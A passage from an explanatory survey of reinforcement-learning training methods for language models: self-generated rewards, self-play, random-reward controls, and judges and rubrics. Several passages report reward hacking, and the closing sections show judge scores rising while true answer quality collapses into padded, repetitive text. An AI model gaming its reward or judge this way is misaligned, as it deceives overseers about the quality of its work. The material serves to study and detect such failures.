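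The pair of answers on which the networks disagree most is not always the pair with the closest predicted result. If all 100 networks give an answer a 50% chance of winning, the variance is zero, and the method is unlikely to choose that pair for labeling. If half of the networks predict a 90% chance and the other half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16, and one label can show which half is closer to the truth. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

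The experiment simulated all the human preferences with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. Because the same simulator judged the final results, the experiment can't show whether the trained model, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma, learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Real people are also less consistent than the simulator, which might make each label less useful.

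As described, the new method generates about 32 answers per label, including those it uses only for training, while the standard method generates about four. That is roughly 640,000 answers for the new method's 20,000 labels and 800,000 for the standard method's 200,000, so the new method used a tenth as many labels but generated only about 20% fewer answers.

The paper also projects a 1,000-fold gain, in which a million labels would match the standard method's results with a billion. The researchers extrapolated this figure by fitting a two-parameter curve to each method's results and extending both curves far beyond the data. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, so a billion labels would be 5,000 times as many as the standard method used in any run.

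### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and compared different training sets, including one with a single problem.

| Training problems | MATH-500 | Average of six maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
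| 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

Training on a single problem did not reduce the number of attempts. The training program filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight answers to each copy, making 1,024 attempts per step, the same number as with the larger set. After 1,400 steps, the model had made about 1.4 million attempts at one question. Choosing the problem also required additional training, because the researchers first trained on all 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much the success rate on each had varied. The choice was not critical, since most of the problems they tried individually raised the MATH-500 score by 30 points or more.

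One of the effective training problems asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. Solving it requires finding the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The untrained model already answered 12.7 more than half the time, and the answer key's 12.8 is inaccurate. Accuracy on the training problem was close to 100% before step 100, but test scores kept rising for well over 1,000 more steps. Eventually the model's answers to the training problem mixed correct calculation with multilingual gibberish, while its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

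Training on one problem about a sail raised scores in every area of MATH-500, including geometry and number theory, which that problem can't teach. The model must already have had most of the necessary knowledge, and training made it more likely to use it, an effect called elicitation. Part of the gain came from learning to present answers in the format that the checker accepts, which also explains much of the gain from training on the full set. In another run, the researchers removed the reward and only encouraged the model to vary its word choices. The MATH-500 score still rose by 27.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the gain from training on one problem with the reward.

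Given these results, a large rise on a benchmark is poor evidence that a model has learned new mathematics, especially if it starts from a low score. The results don't show that reinforcement learning can only elicit abilities the model already has, because the run with 1,209 problems was short and used a small model, and neither run tested whether more problems would help with questions far beyond the model's starting ability.

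*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that training on one well-chosen maths problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several subjects worked better than any single natural one. But the model must be able to solve the problem sometimes. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the two problems that did not produce 30-point gains were ones on which the model had difficulty earning any reward.

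## Training experiments with rewards the model makes itself

In most experiments so far, the reward came from an answer key, a set of tests or a stand-in for human judgement. Other experiments replace some or all of this with the model's own output, such as a vote among its answers, its confidence, or problems it generates for itself to solve.

STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) is an early example. The model writes out its reasoning on many problems, keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, trains on those and repeats the process. When it fails a problem, it is given the answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. STaR therefore needs an answer key. The self-rewarding model of Yuan and colleagues (2024) did not use one. It wrote several replies to each request, scored them itself, and trained to prefer the replies with high scores.

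### Confidence and majority vote

For questions with a single right answer, a model can produce a reward without marking anything. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, divide these intrinsic rewards into two families. One rewards confidence, for example with the average log-probability of the T tokens in an attempt y at question x:

r(y) = (1/T) · Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

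The other rewards agreement, through a majority vote among N attempts:

r(yᵢ) = 1 if its answer is the most common of the N answers, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a model answers two questions eight times each. On the earlier primes question, four attempts give the right answer, 77. The other is a well-known trick question: if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Four attempts give 10 cents, which is wrong, two give 5 cents, which is right, and two give something else. On both questions, GRPO gives an advantage of +1 to the four attempts with the most common answer and −1 to the other four. Training therefore makes 77 more likely, but it also makes 10 cents more likely and 5 cents less likely.

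He and colleagues calculate how far this goes. If p is the share of attempts that give the most common answer and β is the strength of the drift penalty, the best policy under the voting reward has the share

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The table applies this repeatedly to the two questions with β = 1, starting each round from the result of the previous one.

| Rounds | 77 (right) | 10 cents (wrong) | 5 cents (right) |
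|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| 2 | 88% | 88% | 6% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 0.3% |

Their theorem assumes that the most common answer to a question never changes and that its share rises with every update. Under these assumptions, the share approaches 100%, and the combined share of all other answers is multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round. The final model therefore always gives the original majority answer. They extend the analysis to confidence rewards, so both kinds of reward make answers that were already likely even more likely.

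The theorem's rate holds only if each round reaches its best policy, and a real update gets only part of the way there. The two assumptions as worded also don't quite guarantee that the share reaches 100%, because it could keep rising but level off below that. The calculation penalises drift from the latest model. If it penalised drift from the original model instead, the shares in the table would stop at 73%. With a weak penalty, such as β = 0.01, the choice of model would make no practical difference.

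### Why scores rise and then fall

To test this, He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 maths problems, once using votes as the reward and once using the answer key. At first, the model trained with votes scored as well as the one trained with the key, or better, on three competition benchmarks. Then its test scores fell while the voting reward kept rising, as its attempts agreed with one another more often but were correct less often.

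The experiments tested five intrinsic rewards and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of attempts. Nearly every setting ended in decline. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the problems.

The theorem explains the rise in accuracy better than the fall. In the example, average accuracy over the two questions starts at 37.5%, climbs to 50% as both answers become certain, and should then stay there. For accuracy to fall further, the most common answer has to change from right to wrong on some questions. The theorem assumes this can't happen, but it can in a real network because all questions share the same parameters. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) cites an extreme case in which models trained for a long time on agreement ignored the question and gave a fixed answer, which always matches the majority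 vote.

Confidence rewards fail in other ways. If the reward is the probability of the whole attempt, shorter attempts tend to score higher. When each token has a probability of 90%, ten tokens have a joint probability of 35% and fifty have 0.5%. In He and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with this reward wrote shorter and shorter answers. Averaging over tokens removes this bias but encourages repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Performance declined most slowly with voting and with self-certainty, a gentler confidence reward.

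He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using a confidence reward. On 22 of them, it became more confident in its original answer, whether or not that answer was right. It changed its answer on the other three, from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one.

Training on six problems where the highest-scoring attempt was mostly wrong still taught the model to answer two unseen problems correctly. The model had also improved on these two when it trained on them directly, so its answers to them were probably unusually easy to change.

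### When self-made rewards are safer

Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse. He and colleagues ran 600 updates on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, so the model went through the smallest set 600 times and the largest only about once. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but not with 512 or more. In three repeats, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did. They attribute this to the model memorising answers to a few problems without changing much else. Its outputs drifted about half as far from the original model's with 32 problems as with 512. These results are suggestive, but 600 updates are too few to rule out a later collapse.

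They then chose 32 problems on which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and made up more than 40% of the total. After 100 steps, none of the answers that training rewarded was correct, yet scores on two maths competitions still improved. The rewarded answers can't have taught the model how to solve those problems. It seems more likely that the model learned to format its answers better or use its existing skills more readily, as in the earlier experiment where a model improved when training only encouraged it to vary its word choices.

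Small question sets suit test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the answers. With rewards based on voting, accuracy on 40 competition problems rose and then stayed steady, and scores on a different competition rose too. This could help someone with a fixed batch of hard questions, but the resulting score isn't comparable with the score of a model that hasn't trained on the test questions.

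How long a model trains before it collapses may also indicate how much it would gain from ordinary training with an answer key. He et al. define the model collapse step as the point at which the voting reward matches the true reward less than 1% of the time. Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did, and measuring it took 5.6 times fewer tokens than running the ordinary training.

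With the fastest settings, the seven models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. These steps form two clusters, so the evidence mainly shows that the measure can separate weak candidates from strong ones. The training needs no answer key, but checking whether the voting reward matches the true reward requires one. He et al. nevertheless describe the measure as needing none.

He et al. call eventual collapse inevitable, but their results don't establish that. A small Qwen model already trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1 kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout the run. The corresponding base model collapsed by step 200, and a Llama base model by step 40.

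They expect more from checks whose reliability doesn't depend on the model, such as running code or verifying a formal proof. A proof checker is as accurate on a hard theorem as on an easy one. Their experiment tested a case in between, using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 2, 3 and 4. The model proposed a solution and then, with a separate prompt, judged whether it was correct. This judgement is easy because it only requires doing the arithmetic.

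Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own judge, and the reward became less accurate. The reward then recovered, and true accuracy kept rising, unlike with a confidence reward. But the 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts, while an instruction-trained version succeeded with both and rose from about 60% to over 80%. The result supports using self-made rewards where checking is much easier than solving, but it is weaker evidence for tasks where the model can't reliably check its work.

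### Models that set their own problems

Voting still requires someone to supply the questions. Self-play removes this requirement by having a model, or two copies of it, both set problems and solve them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, did this with short Python programs:

1. The model writes a program and an input for it.
2. Python runs the program twice. If it fails, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs, the training program discards the task.
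3. The same model tries to solve the task. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or reconstruct the program from examples.
4. Python checks the solution, and training updates the model as both setter and solver.

The setter's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails. The reward is therefore highest for problems that the solver solves only occasionally.

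Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the outside check as well. Their setter writes maths questions, a separate solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer serves as the answer key. If p̂ is the share of attempts that give that answer, the setter earns

1 − 2·|p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The table compares the two rewards before any penalties.

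| Solver's success rate, or agreement in R-Zero | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero does not directly reward the setter for writing good questions. A vague question can split the solver's answers as evenly as a hard one and earn the same reward. The solver trains only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers agree. This filter removes the most confused questions but can let through some that are merely ambiguous.

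Both methods produced sizeable gains. The next table gives average scores in per cent. The averages for Absolute Zero cover code and maths tests, while those for R-Zero cover only maths tests, so the two methods can't be compared directly.

| Method and starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 |
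| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Absolute Zero, Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3 4B | 42.6 | 49.1 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3 8B | 48.6 | 53.6 |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker 3B (based on Llama) | 26.6 | 29.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Its maths score rose by 15 points although it trained only on code. "Zero data" refers only to this stage of training, since the starting model had already learned from large amounts of code and text written by people.

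For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, R-Zero did about as well as training on a labelled set of maths problems (49.1% against 49.0%). Two rounds of R-Zero before training on the labelled set gave 51.3%, so the self-made problems improved the model beyond what the labelled set did alone.

### How the setter goes wrong

R-Zero's gains stopped within a few rounds. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three and lost 2.5 points in the fourth. Wang and colleagues' 15-round rerun of R-Zero, described earlier, also peaked early. Larger models kept improving for longer in other systems too. Absolute Zero's 3-billion-parameter model levelled off on tasks like those it trained on, while the larger ones were still improving after 200 steps. *Tool-R0* (2026), which applies self-play to the use of software tools, also found that smaller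 models reach their limit sooner.

One cause is that the voted answers used as the answer key became less accurate as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues checked the voted answers to 200 R-Zero questions from each of the first three rounds against GPT-4o's answers, and the share that were correct fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o also makes mistakes. On the third set, voting was still more accurate than a single attempt, which was right about half the time, but more than a third of the voted answers used to train the solver were wrong.

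The questions can also become repetitive even when they look varied. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes this to how self-play systems measure variety. R-Zero compares the wording of questions within one batch, so a setter can return to old questions in a later batch, or test the same skill in different words.

A perfect answer check doesn't remove the setter's bad incentives. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every proof. The experiment started with 3,323 theorems and a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on proofs. For each theorem the solver hadn't yet proved, the setter wrote an easier, related one.

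When the setter's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, the setter drifted towards long, convoluted theorems. More than 80% of its theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with under 10% of the original theorems, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could prove many of these theorems and got plenty of practice, but it made less progress on the original ones.

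Bailey and colleagues added a guide, a frozen copy of the starting model that scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity. They multiply this score by the reward for difficulty, so a setter can't make up for an ugly or irrelevant theorem by making it hard. From curves fitted to their results, they predict that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the guide and 65.5% without it. They treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, and this one is only slightly larger, at 1.6 points.

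The guide mattered less than showing the setter the unsolved theorems. With neither, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems. Freezing the setter gave an intermediate result, because the solver could soon solve everything the setter wrote.

The full method proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved. It made twice as many attempts in total, though many of them were on theorems it had generated itself. It also overtook a 671-billion-parameter model, but the comparison is uneven because the large model had four attempts per theorem, while the small one had made 6.3 million attempts by then, or about 1,900 for each original theorem.

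### Filtering the problems

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that controlling which problems enter training matters more than changing the reward, which is how researchers often respond to collapse. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in a set-up like Absolute Zero's, where the solver predicts what a Python program will print. Their filter admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice.

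They switched the filter on and off and varied the rewards. A grounded solver was rewarded for matching Python's output, while a voting solver's reward was the share of its 16 attempts that agreed. The setter's reward was based on either Python's output or the setter's own claim about that output. They repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language in which every valid expression gives exactly one integer. The table shows final accuracy in per cent.

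| Filter | Setter's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14 | 53 |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 71 | 61 |
| On | Grounded | Voting | 67 | 63 |
| On | Own claim | Voting | 67 | 60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | Own claim | Grounded | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | Grounded | Voting | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | Own claim | Voting | 0.7 | 18 |

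With the filter on, voting worked almost as well as checking against Python. Without the filter, every Python run collapsed, even those with a grounded reward. The setter had begun to write programs whose output was often impossible to predict correctly because it depended on chance or on details of how Python displays numbers. In the voting runs, the solver learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct. This happened faster when the setter's reward was grounded. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the setter's cleaner tasks, which made agreement easier to reach.

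Small leaks in the filter did less harm at first. When it let through 5% of bad programs from the start, agreement during training began to diverge from correctness, but test accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy was still 65% when the filter let through 20% of bad programs, but fell to 0.4% when it let through 40%. Even then, an average over several kinds of test stayed slightly above its starting level, so the average alone would not have shown the collapse.

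The voting runs with the filter on still used external information, because the filter runs each program to establish that an answer exists, though it doesn't give the solver that answer. Results in the artificial language also limit the claim that no reward is enough without a filter. A grounded solver held its starting accuracy there with the filter off, because the language can't produce an ambiguous task.

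A filter for well-posed problems isn't always enough either. In experiments by He and colleagues, training with voting-based rewards still collapsed, even though people had written the maths problems and nearly all had a definite answer. Pu and colleagues trained a larger model for at most 700 steps, so their stable runs might have failed later. The strict filter also meant that the setter contributed little late in training, when fewer than 1% of its proposals entered the pool.

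Training can also collapse when the problems are good and the grader is reliable. Lin trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competitive programming with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, and an automatic grader for the code. In one run, success rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps and fell to nearly zero by step 200. Success also rose and fell in shorter runs with several random seeds. After ten successive stages, the model ended at 20.7% with GRPO and 11.8% with REINFORCE, but both typically lost about 17 points between the peak and end of each stage. Stopping each stage soon after its expected peak raised the REINFORCE result to 22.2%. A collapse therefore doesn't prove that a self-made reward was at fault. Running the same algorithm with an outside reward would help show whether the reward or the algorithm was the cause.

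### Random rewards as a control

Experiments that report gains need a control as much as those that report failures. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes a control in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. The model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so almost three-quarters of that gain was possible without any information about the answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and most of the Qwen gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 competition.

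On average, a random reward should change nothing, because it raises each token's probability as often as it lowers it. One explanation for the gain is the clipping rule in PPO and GRPO. With a typical limit of 20%, the rule stops an update from raising a token's probability further once it has grown by a factor of 1.2. A token at 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% never reaches it, because no probability can exceed 100%. Random rewards could therefore favour tokens that were already likely. For this Qwen model, those include the first tokens of solutions that reason in code, an approach that works well for this model.

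Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) concludes that random rewards mainly helped the model recall these problems. The same team built a generator of new arithmetic problems. Only correct rewards gave lasting gains on those problems, according to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026).

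Contamination may not explain everything. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a small improvement on LiveMathBench, which it treats as free of leaks, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. This looks more like the model formatting its answers better or using a dormant skill. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that what matters is the model's existing ability at the task, which can be high without any leak. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent gain and sometimes did harm. The studies used different prompts and clipping settings, so the dispute remains open.

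Self-made rewards should be compared with random ones on the same model and test, because many of the largest gains come from Qwen models on older maths benchmarks, where random rewards also do well. Absolute Zero and R-Zero both gained much less on models from the Llama family. This may be because self-play works better on stronger models, or because part of the gain on Qwen had little to do with the reward.

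Two results are harder to explain this way. One comes from Pu and colleagues' artificial language, which was new to the model, although the gain of 7 to 10 points was measured on only 150 questions. The results on Lean theorems are better evidence, because a remembered final answer gets no credit without a valid proof, and the comparison was with reinforcement learning that used correct rewards on the same theorems.

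## Training experiments with judges and rubrics

Another model usually scores responses to requests for medical advice, research reports or short stories, because these tasks have no reliable checker like the one Lean provides for theorems. Majority voting can't replace the checker, because two good stories won't match.

### Preference models and judges that reason

The oldest design is the reward model, as in InstructGPT. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe the usual version, a language model with an added output layer that gives each answer a single number r. Training fits these numbers to people's choices using the Bradley–Terry formula:

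P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

A lead of one point means that A should win 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. The score comes with no explanation, and it becomes less reliable on text unlike the training data. Collecting the comparisons also takes a lot of work. *StoryAlign* (2026), a paper on judging stories, mentions one collection with 43,827 human-labelled pairs.

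A judge model needs fewer labels, or none, because it can follow written instructions. It can also reason before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained 8-billion-parameter judges to reproduce the scores of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a judge that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning reached 80, and one that wrote about 980 reached 89. The extra reasoning takes a lot of compute because the judge has to read every attempt. In their training runs, the reasoning judge used as many processors as the model being trained.

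Judges can also be more accurate when they consider several criteria separately. Kwok and colleagues had a judge choose between successful and failed attempts at computer tasks. It chose correctly 75% to 76% of the time with any one of three criteria and 78% of the time when they averaged all three.

### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric takes this further by giving each prompt its own list of criteria. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Rubrics as Rewards*, a judge marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0), and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

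r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

A right-or-wrong reward is a rubric with one criterion. One of their examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood during the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 to avoid correcting the acidity too fast. The table applies the weights from their experiments to two invented answers. Answer A calculates the full dose and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends the safe dose and explains why, but shows no calculation.

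| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Interprets the blood values as severe | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
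| **Score** | 5.3 | 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

The dangerous answer scores 0.02 higher. In a group of these two answers, GRPO would turn that difference into advantages of +1 and −1, because it divides by the standard deviation. A higher weight on the dose would fix this rubric, but somebody would have to notice the problem first. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, although it is harder to see where such a score comes from.

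"Rubrics as Rewards" trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. Other language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers. Compared with training on a judge's 1-to-10 scores without a rubric, training with rubrics raised results by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

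A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer. It used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
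| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Either aid raised the score by about eight points, and a rubric based on a reference answer raised it by twelve. Much of the benefit therefore comes from giving the judge information about what a good answer contains, which can be done without a list of criteria.

GPT-4o-mini both assigned the training rewards and scored the HealthBench answers, so some of the HealthBench gain could come from learning that model's scoring biases. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the smaller gain there is better evidence of improvement.

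Rubrics can also help on tasks with an answer key, by scoring the reasoning as well as the result. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining answer checks with rubric scores did better than using either alone.

### Rubrics and judges that change during training

A rubric written in advance can't anticipate every habit a model picks up. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that only requires the answer to mention limewater turning milky. An answer that adds irrelevant chemistry and one that adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide both get full marks.

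The method adds criteria to the rubric during training. At each step, it pairs eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version. A second model, o3-mini, looks for differences between the paired answers that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into about eight new weighted criteria. GPT-4.1-mini then scores the answers on both the old and new criteria.

They also prove a limit on the harm from missing criteria. If the true reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, then

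‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ √(E‖∇log π‖²) · Σ|w_missing|

where g is the policy gradient under each reward. Adding a missing criterion lowers the limit. However, the proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs there with the right weight, and o3-mini might add one that doesn't.

The experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first three columns below show the percentage of the model's answers that a judge preferred to a comparison answer after training on everyday requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge for the first column. The last column shows accuracy after separate training on expert science and maths questions.

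| Training reward | Held-out requests | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Judge without a rubric | 51.3 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 34.5 |
| Fixed rubric written by people | 62.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
| Rubric with added criteria | 68.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 38.1 |

The growing rubric did best in every column. But its 25-point gain over the untrained model on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, shrinks to about two points after an adjustment for answer length, so longer answers may explain most of the gain. On GPQA-Diamond, its lead over the fixed rubric is about four questions out of 198. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a conference talk, also credits dynamic rubrics with reducing reward hacking at high reward. The benchmark scores above are only indirect evidence for that claim.

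In this method, the rubric changes but the judge doesn't learn. SpyRL trains both abilities through a game similar to the party game Undercover, according to 机器之心 (2026), in *走出数学与代码，大模型还能自我进化吗？*, an article from a Chinese technology outlet:

1. Several players receive the same writing task, but one of them, the spy, gets a version with key information hidden.
2. Each player writes a summary or story.
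3. The players read all the texts and vote on who the spy was.
4. A correct vote earns a reward. A writer's reward falls with the number of votes against it.

The program chose the spy, so it can check the votes exactly without needing a judge to rate quality. Training alternates between the two roles, concentrating on writing when spies become easy to find and on detection when they become hard to find.

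Ten doctoral students rated 400 creative-writing samples without knowing which model had written them. On two sets of writing tasks, they preferred SpyRL's text to the starting model's in 80% and 85% of comparisons. They also preferred it to text from R-Zero and Absolute Zero in 72% to 80.5% of comparisons, but those methods train on maths and code, so they aren't strong baselines for writing. The game rewards text that doesn't seem to be missing information, which should encourage completeness and coherence. It is less clear why it would reward originality, although another comparison, judged by GPT-4o, also showed a large improvement in originality.

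As a different approach to self-improvement, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) tries to use the generation–verification gap, described earlier for maths, in tasks without an automatic check.

### Rewarding the likelihood of a reference answer

If someone has already written a good answer, training can do without a judge. The model writes its reasoning z for a question x, and the program then measures how probable the model finds the reference answer a\* after that reasoning. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared several versions, including these two:

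r = π(a\* | x, z)  or  r = log π(a\* | x, z)

For a short answer such as 77, the first reward equals the average score the model would get if it answered many times after the same reasoning. Training on it therefore optimizes the same objective as grading against an answer key, but with less noise. For long answers, the reward is close to zero. Suppose the reference has 100 tokens and better reasoning raises the probability of each from 0.90 to 0.91. The probability of the whole answer rises from about 0.00003 to 0.00008, which is too small a change to train on. Its logarithm rises from −10.5 to −9.4, a much larger change.

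Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models. On maths problems with short answers, the log reward did as well as right-or-wrong rewards or slightly better. On long answers (written proofs and replies to general requests), using the plain probability as the reward produced no progress. The log reward did only as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, and the models' reasoning shrank to almost nothing. Attempts to keep the reasoning long made the results worse.

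The gradient of the log reward suggests why it behaves like fine-tuning:

log π(a\* | x, z)·∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(a\* | x, z)

The first term reinforces useful reasoning, and the second directly trains the model to write the reference answer. If the model gains little from reasoning before a long answer, most of the improvement can come from the second term. These tests measured the likelihood of reference answers, so no judge could distort the results. However, a good answer in different words would get no credit.

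Other versions change how the program uses the reference. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two. RLPR averages the reference's token probabilities and subtracts the score the reference gets without the reasoning. NOVER ranks the attempts in a group by how predictable they make the reference. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) measures how likely the reference is given the model's own answer, so a partly correct answer can earn partial credit. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) extracts points of content and style from the reference and checks for them with fixed rules.

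### When the judge's score rises and quality falls

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Training raises the total, and if bias is easier to raise than quality, the score can keep rising while quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation. *RubricArmor* (2026) recounts that Gao and colleagues demonstrated this for learned reward models in 2023, and that more recent studies find it with rubrics too.

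Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also scored Qwen3-8B's answers to difficult HealthBench questions. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a similar science run, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. By then, the science answers were full of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the maximum length.

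Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better judge prevents reward hacking in their paper *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and checked the results with a panel of three stronger models from different companies. At each checkpoint, they calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected.

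| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of what the model appeared to learn late in training was therefore wrong by the panel's standard. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. This casts some doubt on the HealthBench gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which also used GPT-4o-mini as its judge, though it doesn't show how much of those gains was real.

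### When the rubric leaves something out

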